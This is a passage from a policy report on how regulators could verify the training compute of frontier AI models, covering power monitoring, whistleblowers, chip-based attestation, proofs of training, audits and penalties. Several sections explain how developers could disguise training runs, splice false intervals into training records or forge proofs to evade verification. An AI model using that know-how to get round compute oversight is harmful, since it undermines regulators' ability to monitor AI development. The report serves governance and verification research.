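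A regulator that doesn't trust a data centre's owner might prefer a meter on the incoming power cable. Large training runs alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and communication among the chips, so the site's power use rises and falls in a recognisable rhythm. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, so electricity bills wouldn't be enough. Nobody had published false-alarm rates for this method when Ansari reviewed the field in April 2026, but *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) has since estimated them from simulated data. Its method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

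Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a real data centre, and other workloads with a similar rhythm can trigger false detections. The method detects that training is happening but doesn't measure how much compute the run uses.

Even a classifier with a small error rate can produce mostly false alarms when large training runs are rare. Suppose a cloud company handles 10,000 jobs in a year, of which 50 are large training runs. If the classifier mislabels 5% of the large runs and 5% of the other jobs, it correctly flags about 48 of the 50 runs. It also wrongly flags about 498 of the other 9,950 jobs, so only about one flagged job in eleven is a large training run.

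| Error rates | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% in each direction | 48 | 498 | 9% |
| As found by Rahman and Tajdari | 49 | 304 | 14% |
| As found by Kimpson and colleagues | 48 | 100 | 33% |
| 5% in each direction, after excluding small jobs | 48 | 8 | 86% |

The last row shows how much billing records would help. If they show that only 200 of the 10,000 jobs used enough chip-hours to matter, including all 50 large runs, the classifier could wrongly flag at most 150 jobs. Filtering by size is necessary because even a perfect classifier would flag thousands of small training runs that no law covers. The other rows apply error rates from particular experiments to an invented set of jobs, so they are only illustrations.

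Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high because of the possible consequences of a cloud company wrongly reporting a customer to the regulator. Rahman and Tajdari point out that the user can adjust the balance between false alarms and missed runs. A regulator searching for hidden training would probably accept more false alarms to miss fewer runs, while a cloud company would rather avoid wrongly accusing its customers.

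The two or three large runs that the classifier misses are a different kind of problem, since a company hiding a run has reason to disguise it. The accuracy of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised jobs. The disguise that worked best against Kimpson and colleagues' power meter made small training runs need 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result, and the meter still caught at least 87% of those runs over a full day. These results are encouraging for regulators, but they cover only the disguises that the researchers thought of.

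*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed two further difficulties: telling whether a run exceeds a compute threshold without invading customers' privacy, and keeping classifiers accurate as chips and software change. The newer classifiers don't read code or data, which addresses much of the privacy concern. But they don't measure a run's size, so an official would have to combine their results with chip-hours.

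### Employees who come forward

An employee may know things that no meter or bill would show, such as why a company relabelled half its synthetic data as a failed experiment. The AI Office has an online reporting tool for people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, including engineers, contractors and compliance staff. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), they can report in any EU language without giving their names and can answer the Office's follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

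Follow-up questions are useful in disputes about compute because the person making a report may at first say only that a figure is wrong. The Office could then ask which training run the figure was for, when the run took place and who calculated the total. With those answers, officials could request specific information from the company under Article 91.

Members of the public can't use the AI Office's general complaints tool to report that a model provider has breached its obligations, because the tool excludes those obligations. A company that builds on a model can complain through a separate channel, but it has to identify itself and explain its case.

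The AI Act also applies the EU's 2019 directive on whistleblowers, which protects people from retaliation when they report breaches of EU law. Erben and colleagues want this kind of protection to cover employees of both AI developers and cloud companies. A cloud engineer could confirm that a run lasted 58 days, but might not know what the customer had declared. The protection will be harder to enforce when the employer and employee are both in the United States.

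California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general or a federal authority that the developer has broken the act, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report such concerns internally. An engineer who only ran the chips would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

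Researchers disagree about how much to expect from whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews are likely to be effective and could verify many different claims. Baker and colleagues agree that such programmes are simple and nearly ready to use, but consider their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A hidden run on 10,000 chips would probably involve engineers, data-centre staff and accountants. A misleading compute estimate for a declared run might involve only the two or three people who prepared the notice, and other staff could believe the report was correct.

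## Verification through chips and training records

An inspector could check a compute figure by collecting records from the chips, or by repeating part of the training to see whether it gives the declared result. Researchers have worked out several such methods, mostly for treaties between rival states. Some would work with today's chips and others need new hardware. The inspector has to know where the chips are to find an undeclared run with any of these methods.

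### Snapshots from the chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a scheme in which the chips keep traces of what they train, the developer keeps records that explain those traces, and the authority keeps track of the chips. With the details that Ansari gives, it works roughly like this:

1. The chip's firmware, its built-in control software, occasionally takes a snapshot of the model parameters in the chip's memory. It computes a digest of the snapshot, and stores the digest or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.
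2. The developer saves enough information about each training run to show how it produced those parameters.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and collect their digests.
4. For each digest, the developer has to identify the training run it came from and prove that the run happened as described.
5. The authority monitors chip sales, so that nobody can build up a large stock of chips that inspectors never sample.

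A digest is far too short to contain the parameters, so inspectors learn no secrets from the chips. The developer's training records are much more sensitive. Shavit considered zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, but found them too inefficient for training runs of this size. He suggested that both sides agree on a neutral group of computers where inspectors could check the records.

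The sample can be small. If a company has 100,000 chips and used 10,000 of them for a hidden run, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one from the run. OpenAI has an estimated equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, so inspectors there would need to sample about 520 chips for a 95% chance of finding one from a run on 10,000. These figures assume that every chip in the run saved a snapshot and that nobody has tampered with the firmware.

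In the invented case, chips at the second cloud company would hold digests that match nothing in the declared record. The developer would have to explain them, even if the inspectors did not know it had continued training there.

### Repeating part of the training

Step 4 requires a proof of training. Jia and colleagues introduced the idea in 2021 as "proof-of-learning". During training, the developer regularly saves checkpoints of the model's parameters and records which data it used between them. An inspector later chooses some of these intervals, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, repeats the training on the recorded data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The results won't match exactly because the hardware introduces small random differences. According to Baker and colleagues, in some experiments these differences were small compared with the signs of cheating.

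If the developer in the invented case saved 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints, repeating 30 of the intervals would take 3% of the original computation, or about 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP. This would cost about $340,000 at the $1.80 an hour that Heim and Koessler assumed for an H100. If the results match, the inspector has good evidence of the model's size and the number of tokens in each interval, and can calculate the run's compute without knowing the utilisation.

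A random sample will probably reveal widespread fraud but will probably miss a single false interval. If 100 of the 1,000 intervals are false, repeating 30 at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one. If only one is false, the chance is 3%.

One false interval may be enough to hide a lot of training. A developer that trained on 33 trillion tokens but declared 15 trillion could submit the genuine beginning and end of the run and leave out the middle, so that only the interval where the two parts join would be false.

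Baker and colleagues suggest catching this kind of splice by running tests that take little compute on every interval. One test, which Choi and colleagues proposed in 2023, looks for abrupt jumps in the parameters. The developer could make the jump less obvious by spreading it over 100 intervals, but the inspector would then probably find a false interval by repeating 30 intervals.

The developer also has to prove that the record starts at the beginning of training. Otherwise it could train a model in secret and submit a record that starts from that model. Choi and colleagues would require the initial parameters to be verifiably random, which would rule out starting from a partly trained model. They would also require the training data to be in a verifiably random order, so that the developer can't arrange it to produce a result chosen in advance.

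In some kinds of reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training material as it goes, so the material can't be put in a random order beforehand. Inspectors would have to check how the model generated the material instead. This gap is serious because reinforcement learning can use a lot of compute.

Researchers have forged some of the proposed proofs of training. Baker and colleagues also describe attacks through the training program itself. For example, a program could appear to train a model while copying in finished parameters that the developer had hidden in the data. Inspectors could require the program to follow the standard structure of training, in which each update depends on the model's errors, and run its parts separately. But these defences respond to known attacks, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could find new ones.

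To protect the developer's secrets, the repeated training would take place on a trusted cluster. The inspectors would supply and guard the computers, while the developer would control everything that leaves the building. The inspectors' software could examine the parameters, data and code, but only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail", would come out.

### Certificates signed by the chip

Secure hardware could produce evidence during training, so inspectors would have less to repeat afterwards. This process, called attestation, relies on secure boot, which lets a chip run only approved system software, and on a secret key inside the chip that the owner can't read. The system software records what the chip does and signs a certificate with the key.

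In the version that Baker and colleagues outline, the developer labels each job before it starts, stating whether it is training and where in memory the model and data are. The system software checks these labels against what the chip does, then certifies that a particular program and dataset produced a particular model. An inspector who trusts the key used to sign the certificate can check it without seeing the program, dataset or model.

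A developer could hide a run by deleting its certificate. To guard against this, the chip could count its certificates with a counter that can only go up, or each certificate could state the chip-hours it covers. If a cloud company had billed the developer for 6.24 million chip-hours and the certificates covered only 5 million, the inspector would ask about the other 1.24 million.

Some of this hardware is already on sale. Nvidia's H100 has secure boot and a key that the manufacturer fuses into the chip. Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have used similar secure hardware to pilot confidential safety tests. The pilot supports the claim that two parties can test a model without showing each other everything, but it didn't measure training compute.

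A certificate for a large training run has to cover thousands of chips working together. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) reported that secure computing on AI chips didn't yet support jobs that use several chips, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation of chips would. A year later, Ansari still treated this as the main obstacle, but he relied on the 2025 report.

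Security flaws are the other obstacle. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies of this type. Some flaws are in parts of the chip that software updates can't change, so fixing them could mean replacing the chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Counting operations on the chip

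A meter on each chip would measure compute more directly. The H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, memory use and communication with other chips. Ansari thinks adapting them would be the cheapest option, but also the weakest against a dishonest owner, because engineers designed them to find faults and the firmware can access them.

He also describes a design by Petrie for thousands of small security blocks spread across a chip. Each block has an allowance that falls as the chip computes. When the allowance runs out, the block stops part of the chip. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors would equal 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari suspects the blocks would need to be larger to resist attacks that read secrets from a chip's power use or disrupt its voltage.

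Even a perfect meter wouldn't give the figure the EU asks for. If the developer in the invented case had saved memory by repeating the whole forward pass, its chips would have performed about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold. The European Commission excludes the repeated operations, so the legal total would still be 9 × 10^24, which is below it.

The Commission also excludes failed experiments, which a counter cannot identify. Besides the counter's reading, an inspector would need a record of which jobs the chip ran and what the developer did with the results.

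### A separate processor in a sealed enclosure

Petrie and colleagues propose placing a second, simpler processor between the AI chip and outside systems. They call it a guarantee processor, and the whole system a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A sealed enclosure would contain the AI chip, the guarantee processor and the memory.

Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could encrypt it and sign statements about it. Guarantee processors in different enclosures would exchange signed data and combine it into one statement about the whole run. An official could receive proof that a model took less than 10^25 FLOP to train without learning the exact figure, the model's design or the data. The processors could also show that their chips had never trained a model that took more than that.

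If somebody tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys, so the device could no longer sign anything. The owner or a regulator could also choose a version that permanently disables the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source, so that developers can check it for spying functions and inspectors for ways to cheat.

The processor could also enforce rules, for example by blocking large training jobs that don't have a licence. A reporting rule doesn't need this enforcement, and it would let whoever controlled the licences shut down a company's computing. Chip-importing countries would object to giving another government that power.

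Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and to have simpler rules. Ansari adds that nobody has published an estimate of how much the AI chip would slow down if all the data passed through a second processor.

### Accounting for all the computing in a data centre

Inspectors can use compute accounting to check for hidden training runs by elimination. If they know how much computing a data centre can do and have verified jobs that used nearly all of it, too little is left for another large run.

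Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s, which provide 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. The owner declares three kinds of work, and the inspectors verify the number of operations in each, for example by rerunning samples of the work. They then divide each number by the speed they think the chips achieved, again taking an H100's peak as 10^15 FLOP/s, to estimate the chip-hours used.

| Work | Verified FLOP | Assumed utilisation | Chip-hours (millions) |
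|---|---|---|---|
| Declared training run | 9 × 10^24 | 40% | 6.25 |
| Smaller experiments | 5 × 10^24 | 40% | 3.47 |
| Running models for customers | 8 × 10^24 | 20% | 11.11 |
| Total explained | | | 20.83 |
| Unexplained | | | 0.77 |

At 40% utilisation, the unexplained hours are enough for a run of about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A hidden run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 6.9 million hours, so the inspectors could rule it out if their assumptions were correct.

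The result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. If every job ran a quarter more efficiently than the inspectors thought, the declared work would have taken only 16.67 million hours. The owner would have had 4.93 million hours left, enough for a hidden run of 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP at 50% utilisation.

Inspectors could assume the higher efficiency to be safe, but then an honest owner that achieved only 40% and 20% could not account for the same 4.93 million hours. Baker and colleagues suggest calculating the best utilisation a particular cluster can achieve and helping owners reach it. Inspectors could also compare the chips' power use over time with the pattern expected from each declared job.

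The size of training run that inspectors can rule out depends on the error in their accounting and on the owner's total computing power. The table assumes 40% utilisation and accounts that cover 90 days.

| Computing power | Largest hidden run with a 1% error | Largest hidden run with a 5% error | Error that would hide 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 32% |
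| 100,000 H100s | 3.1 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 3.2% |
| 1.74 million H100s | 5.4 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 0.18% |

For a company the size of OpenAI, even a 1% error could therefore hide a run more than five times the EU threshold. Baker and colleagues say methods based on outside measurements suit rules that tolerate a fairly large margin of error. They give no overall error rate, but such methods seem unlikely to get below 0.2% when utilisation can vary from under 1% to about 90%.

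Inspectors could do better by accounting for each cluster separately. With a 5% error, a developer could hide only 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days on a cluster of 10,000 H100s, so hiding a run of 10^25 FLOP would require spare time on at least seven such clusters. Those clusters would have to exchange data, and inspectors could look for that traffic on the network connecting them.

An owner hiding a run also has a reason to exaggerate its other work. It could declare the same job twice, or declare useless calculations that it never performed. Besides rerunning samples of the declared work, inspectors would need to look for duplicate jobs and unused calculations. Under a compute threshold, by contrast, the developer wants a declared run to look smaller.

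### Combining methods in layers

Baker and colleagues organise these methods into six layers. Ideally, each layer could verify compliance by itself, so someone who defeated one would still face the others.

| Layer | What inspectors would rely on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Signed certificates | Flaws may be impossible to repair |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | Full coverage needs redesigned hardware |
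| Sensors outside the chip | Compute accounting, with repeated training | Measurement error and forged records |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who come forward | Loyal or poorly informed staff |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Staff who lie well |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted communications | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

FlexHEG can be grouped with network taps because it monitors the chip from outside. A simpler tap could copy data passing between servers, but Baker and colleagues estimate that one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it could keep only random samples. Nobody had worked out how to prove from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program.

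The layers based on people are closest to ready. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini, so many people might notice a large violation. Baker and colleagues expect evasion of the technical layers to remain possible until researchers make substantial progress. Their study is a RAND working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed.

Inspectors can confirm a declared run by repeating the training, and can search a known data centre through compute accounting, but neither method can find an unknown data centre. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think verification would fail first at finding these hidden sites as the compute needed for dangerous models falls. Smaller hidden sites look more like ordinary buildings, whereas inspectors can watch each chip in a known data centre however low the threshold is.

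They estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres only above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. The cluster in the invented case is about that size, and a developer could train on a smaller one for longer. They also cite Epoch AI's finding that public sources could locate the data centres holding only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch AI searched only for large, visible sites, so a government with access to sales records and building permits should be able to find more.

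### How ready the methods are

In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware. Some appear in more than one row because a simple version is ready before a secure one.

| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud records; workload classification with cooperative cloud companies; rough power monitoring; analysis of trade data; physical inspection; refusing customers access to cloud computing; export controls; licensing based on reports; limits on chipmaking equipment |
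| Near-term | Workload classification that resists disguise; identity checks on cloud customers; locating chips by software; chip registries; attestation with commercial hardware; limits on cluster networks; wider controls on chip production |
| Requires research and development | Operation counters; attestation of training jobs; proofs of training; FlexHEG; attestation that resists determined attackers; tamper-resistant location tracking; off-switches; remote disabling; licences that the hardware enforces |
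| Speculative | Runs that need several parties' approval; limits on communication built into chips |

Ansari judged the ratings from published work and did not survey engineers, and secret projects may be further along. Nearly everything that could measure a training run directly is in the third row. Repeating training is there because the protocols are unproven, although it doesn't necessarily need new chips.

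Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that verification methods built into chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, then another 4 years to reach enough of the world's chips. If work had started when Ansari wrote, the methods would be in wide use between late 2031 and early 2034. He warns that chip manufacturing may spread to too many companies and countries for governments to insist on the new designs, by about 2032 on a pessimistic view or about 2036 on an optimistic one.

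Experiments published in 2026 partly revise one of the ratings. Two groups (Rahman and Tajdari; Kimpson and colleagues) have now systematically tested workload classifiers against deliberate disguise, which Ansari said nobody had done. Their results don't shorten the timetable for operation counters or proofs of training.

Deployment could take less than four years by one measure. If the computing power of chips sold keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, then two years after a new feature is introduced, chips with that feature would provide about 84% of all the computing power ever sold. The older chips would still exist, and of the methods discussed here, only those that work from outside the chip, such as sensors and repeated training, could cover them without replacing hardware.

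### What a domestic rule needs

Ansari considers proofs of training, operation counters and FlexHEG most suitable for treaties, and favours cloud records, identity checks, workload classification, attestation and licensing for domestic rules. A treaty inspector has to plan for a government that can take chips apart in a specialist laboratory or plant a flaw at the factory. A company avoiding a reporting rule is more likely to alter firmware or disguise a training run, and existing security features offer some protection against that.

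A domestic regulator can also use legal powers in place of some technical safeguards. It can make tampering an offence, demand original logs and question staff. It may therefore be enough for a chip to reveal tampering afterwards, even if it can't prevent it.

The regulator could begin with a much simpler version of Shavit's scheme. During training, a developer would send it digests of each day's checkpoint and of the training log, but keep the files themselves. If the regulator later doubted the compute figure, it could demand the files, confirm that they matched the digests and rerun a few intervals of training. Baker and colleagues include timing constraints of this kind among their defences, because a consistent record is harder to invent once the developer has committed to the earlier parts.

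This would need no new chips, and the storage would be manageable. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, so 26 daily checkpoints would take up about 5 terabytes. Repeating the training exactly also requires the training program's internal state, which can be several times larger. Daily checkpoints would make each interval more expensive to repeat, at about $430,000 in the invented case, so the developer might keep more frequent checkpoints in its own files.

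The digests would also help with disputes over what counts toward the threshold. If a developer recorded half its synthetic data as ordinary training material in March, it couldn't secretly change the entry to "failed experiment" in April after seeing that its total was above the threshold. But it could still choose the convenient label from the start, and there would be no digests for a run it never reported to the regulator.

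The stronger methods have drawbacks that a reporting rule may not justify. Network taps need either unencrypted data or the decryption keys, which could make a model easier to steal. Both sides would have to inspect the taps for hidden functions. Strict accounting might also prevent developers from repeating calculations to save memory, and Baker and colleagues say this would make training substantially less efficient. These drawbacks are easier to justify when a false declaration could undermine a treaty than when the immediate consequence is a missing notice to the AI Office.

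The EU's rule, however, also covers American and Chinese developers whose chips the Commission can't inspect, and a foreign government might help a developer resist. The Commission could receive digests from anywhere, but to repeat the training it would need access to the parameters and data on computers that both sides trusted. A trusted cluster at the developer's site would keep those files there, but the Commission would still need permission to install and guard it.

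## Audits, penalties and the incentive to report truthfully

A regulator that can't measure a training run can still have an auditor examine the developer's records, and can penalise a developer whose reports are false or missing. Illinois is the first US state to require audits of large AI developers, but its law doesn't require auditors to check compute. The European Commission can fine the largest companies hundreds of millions of euros, while the main penalties in the US state laws have a maximum of $1 million to $3 million per violation.

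### What an Illinois auditor examines

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), enacted in July 2026, uses the same thresholds as California, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. California and New York have no equivalent duty, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

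The auditor checks whether the developer complied with Section 10 of the act. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new frontier model, and send summaries of the risks from its internal use of models to the state. It also bans false statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether it has put senior staff in charge and given them enough authority.

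Training compute appears only in the act's definitions. Neither the framework nor the model report has to include it, so an auditor could finish without recalculating any model's compute.

The act gives auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, and an auditor would have a good argument that these include compute records. Suppose a company publishes a report on a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations but none on another model, which it says used 9 × 10^25. The missing report is a breach only if the second model actually used more than 10^26 operations, so the auditor needs to know its compute. But a less thorough auditor might accept the company's list of its frontier models without checking. A company that understates the compute of all its models, so that none appears to exceed the threshold, never has to hire an auditor.

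The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. But an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has some reason not to ask for records that might embarrass the developer.

The developer can also restrict note-taking, forbid copying and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. An auditor can manage under these restrictions when reading a 50-page safety framework. But checking compute could mean analysing months of logs from ten thousand chips, and the auditor would need permission to run its own software at the developer's site.

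State officials see less than the auditor does. The developer sends them a copy of the audit report with trade secrets removed, and it could argue that its compute figures are trade secrets. It must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward, so the attorney general could try to obtain it in a lawsuit.

### How an auditor could check compute

If a law did put the compute figure within the audit, the auditor could start from the developer's payments instead of its calculation. In the invented case, at $1.80 an hour for each H100, the first cloud company would have charged about $11.2 million. The second, where the developer did the training it left out of its declaration, would have charged about $2.5 million, and that payment should appear in the developer's accounts.

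The auditor could then ask both cloud companies to confirm the hours, much as financial auditors ask a bank to confirm a balance. The developer would have to authorise the replies, and the auditor could report a refusal. This would partly make up for the Commission's lack of power over companies that only rent out chips. The auditor would still need training logs to work out utilisation and tell which hours went into which model.

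How much an audit finds depends on its depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, and a review at the lowest level lasts only a few weeks. If the auditors could see the accounts, they could probably find the second cloud company in that time, but they would be unlikely to expose a developer that had carefully edited its logs. Detecting such edits would take an audit at the highest levels, which the paper describes as not yet feasible.

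The Illinois audit seems to fall between these levels. Auditors have a broad right to documents, but the act only requires them to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, not to account for all of a company's chips.

The law firm Cooley (2026) thinks the Illinois act may be the start of a phase in which laws require outside verification as well as disclosure. That is a fair description of the rules on safety frameworks, but not yet of the rules on compute.

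### Auditors in California

California enacted two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor. According to the legal text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that day, only registered auditors may audit the internal controls that companies need to comply with state law.

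AB 1405 has more detailed independence rules than Illinois:

- An auditor can't review a system that it helped to design or operate.
- It can't assign anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months.
- Its staff can't seek or accept a job with the company while they are auditing it.

An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. The final version dropped this, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and immediately apply for a job there. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

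For compute, the most useful rule is that the auditor's report must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access. If the audit covered compute and the developer withheld its cloud bills, the auditor would have to say so. The state can remove auditors from the register for breaking the rules, which gives them a reason to report gaps even when doing so might lose them the client.

The other law creates approved auditors called "independent verification organizations", which must have demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The state has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). An early draft would have given developers a defence against injury claims if one of these bodies had certified their model. A later draft would have required courts to presume that such developers had taken reasonable care. In the final law, an audit is only one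 piece of relevant evidence, so developers have much less reason to pay for one. Virginia has told its officials to study a similar system, according to DLA Piper (2026).

### European evaluators and voluntary promises

The outside evaluators in the EU's Code of Practice test a model's abilities and safeguards, not the company's compute records.

| Arrangement | Does the developer have to take part? | What the outsider examines | Does it cover compute? |
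|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, if it is a large developer, from 2028 | Compliance with the framework and publication duties | Not named, but an auditor could ask |
| California AB 1405 | No | Controls needed to comply with state law | Only if the audit's scope includes it |
| California SB 813 | No | The risks of an AI system or model | Not named |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories only, with exceptions | The model's abilities and safeguards | No |

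Companies made further promises on September 29, 2026, when executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord at the White House. Nobody can fine a company for ignoring the accord. It voluntarily commits the companies to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. AP reported that it also covers an external auditor and a board committee.

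Earlier that month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI laboratories. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match it, the news agency ANI reported. This could be more useful for compute reporting than an annual audit, because someone who works in the building has a fair chance of noticing that a run planned for 26 days is still going after 50. Its usefulness would depend on whether the company let evaluators see its computing schedule and speak to a regulator about it, and the company could withdraw that access at any time.

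### The penalties, and what a regulator has to prove

Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% is higher when turnover exceeds €500 million. The same maximum applies to a missing or late notice, a misleading answer to a request for information, and a refusal to let officials evaluate a model.

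The Commission has to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Negligence covers a company that never added up its compute. The Commission must also consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, so the fine for a notice that arrives a week late should be far below the maximum.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Who can seek it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
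| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | State authorities |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315, missing or false registration | $1,000 a day | Emergency management agency |

Illinois copied its higher penalty for later violations from New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The daily penalty enforces a registration duty that starts in January 2027. Large developers must tell the state their addresses, main owners and contact details, but not how much compute they use. The state will publish a list of registered developers, so anyone can see whether a well-known company is missing.

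The state laws don't clearly cover a false compute figure. Illinois bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their frameworks. A company that falsely says a model used 9 × 10^25 operations hasn't obviously made either kind of statement. The attorney general would probably have to accuse it of failing to publish required documents, which would mean showing that the true figure was above 10^26.

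Rough evidence might be enough to show in court that a run crossed a reporting threshold. In an American civil case, the state normally has to show only that its claim is more likely true than not. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations, and cloud bills and energy records put a run between 8 × 10^25 and 1.8 × 10^26, with a best estimate of 1.2 × 10^26. A court could find that the run probably crossed the threshold, even though an engineer would call the result inconclusive. The European Commission would have a harder time with evidence this uncertain, because EU courts in competition cases resolve real doubts in the company's favor and would probably do the same here.

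Illinois also excuses a false statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This protects honest mistakes, but it would also help a developer that had picked the most convenient of several defensible ways to count its compute.

### When it pays to report

A company that cares only about money will report if the penalty it expects for hiding a run is larger than what it gains by hiding it:

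probability of detection × penalty > gain from not reporting

Take a company with a turnover of €20 billion. Its maximum EU fine is €600 million. If it has a 5% chance of being caught and fined, the expected fine is:

0.05 × €600 million = €30 million

With a cap of $1 million, the expected penalty at the same odds is $50,000.

The 5% chance of detection is only an example, since nobody has measured how often regulators would detect a hidden run. The table shows how likely detection must be for the penalty to outweigh a gain of half a million or ten million, in the penalty's currency.

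| Maximum penalty | Expected penalty at 5% | Odds needed for a gain of 500,000 | Odds needed for a gain of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| €600 million (EU, turnover of €20 billion) | €30 million | 0.08% | 1.7% |
| €15 million (EU, turnover up to €500 million) | €750,000 | 3.3% | 67% |
| $3 million (New York and Illinois, later violations) | $150,000 | 17% | Impossible |
| $1 million (California; first violation elsewhere) | $50,000 | 50% | Impossible |

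If hiding a run is worth $10 million, a $1 million penalty can't deter it even if the company is certain to be caught. An audit that raised the chance of detection from 5% to 20% would raise the expected EU fine from €30 million to €120 million. Under the $1 million cap, the same audit would raise the expected penalty by only $150,000.

The state penalties look less weak if a court counts every missing document as a separate violation. An Illinois developer that hid for a year could commit seven violations by failing to publish a framework and a model report, skipping its audit and missing four quarterly risk summaries. If only the first counted at the lower rate, the maximum would be $1 million plus six times $3 million, or $19 million. Failing to register would add about $365,000. The $19 million is 3.8% of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, which is above the EU's 3%,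 but less than 0.1% for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

The EU calculation also overstates the deterrent by assuming the maximum fine. If the Commission typically imposed a tenth of the maximum, the expected fine for the large company would fall to €3 million.

The benefit of hiding a training run depends on the duties a company avoids by doing so. California's duties are light. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, describes them as little more than adopting a safety plan of the company's choice and being honest about it. A company that already has such a plan gains almost nothing by hiding a run, so even a small penalty might be enough to deter it.

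The EU's duties on models with systemic risk could cost much more if they delay a release. A company with a turnover of €20 billion takes in about €385 million a week. If a new model would raise that by a tenth, each week of delay would cost the company about €38 million in revenue, more than the expected fine of €30 million.

The chance of detection also varies between kinds of false report, although these sums hold it constant. A cloud bill or a former employee could expose a company that reports a quarter of its true compute. But a company whose total is just above the threshold can underreport it by 1% with almost no risk, because the figure is within the Commission's 30% margin of error. A larger fine would do little to deter this, since the chance of proving the breach is close to zero.

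### Reputation, investors and personal liability

The company may lose more than the fine if someone exposes it. Customers might leave, investors might demand better terms, and officials might question everything else it has told them. The condition then becomes:

probability of detection × (penalty + other losses) > gain from not reporting

If a developer gains $10 million by misreporting, with a 5% chance of detection and a $1 million penalty, its other losses from being caught have to exceed $199 million to make misreporting unprofitable on average. That is about 0.2% of the value of a company worth $100 billion, so a slight loss of investor confidence could deter misreporting even though California's fine alone can't.

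Leading developers depend heavily on investors. AI companies in California attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). But investors may not care much about a missing compute notice, and some would be pleased that the company had released its model sooner. They are more likely to react if the company has also misled them, or if the Commission threatens to take the model off the market.

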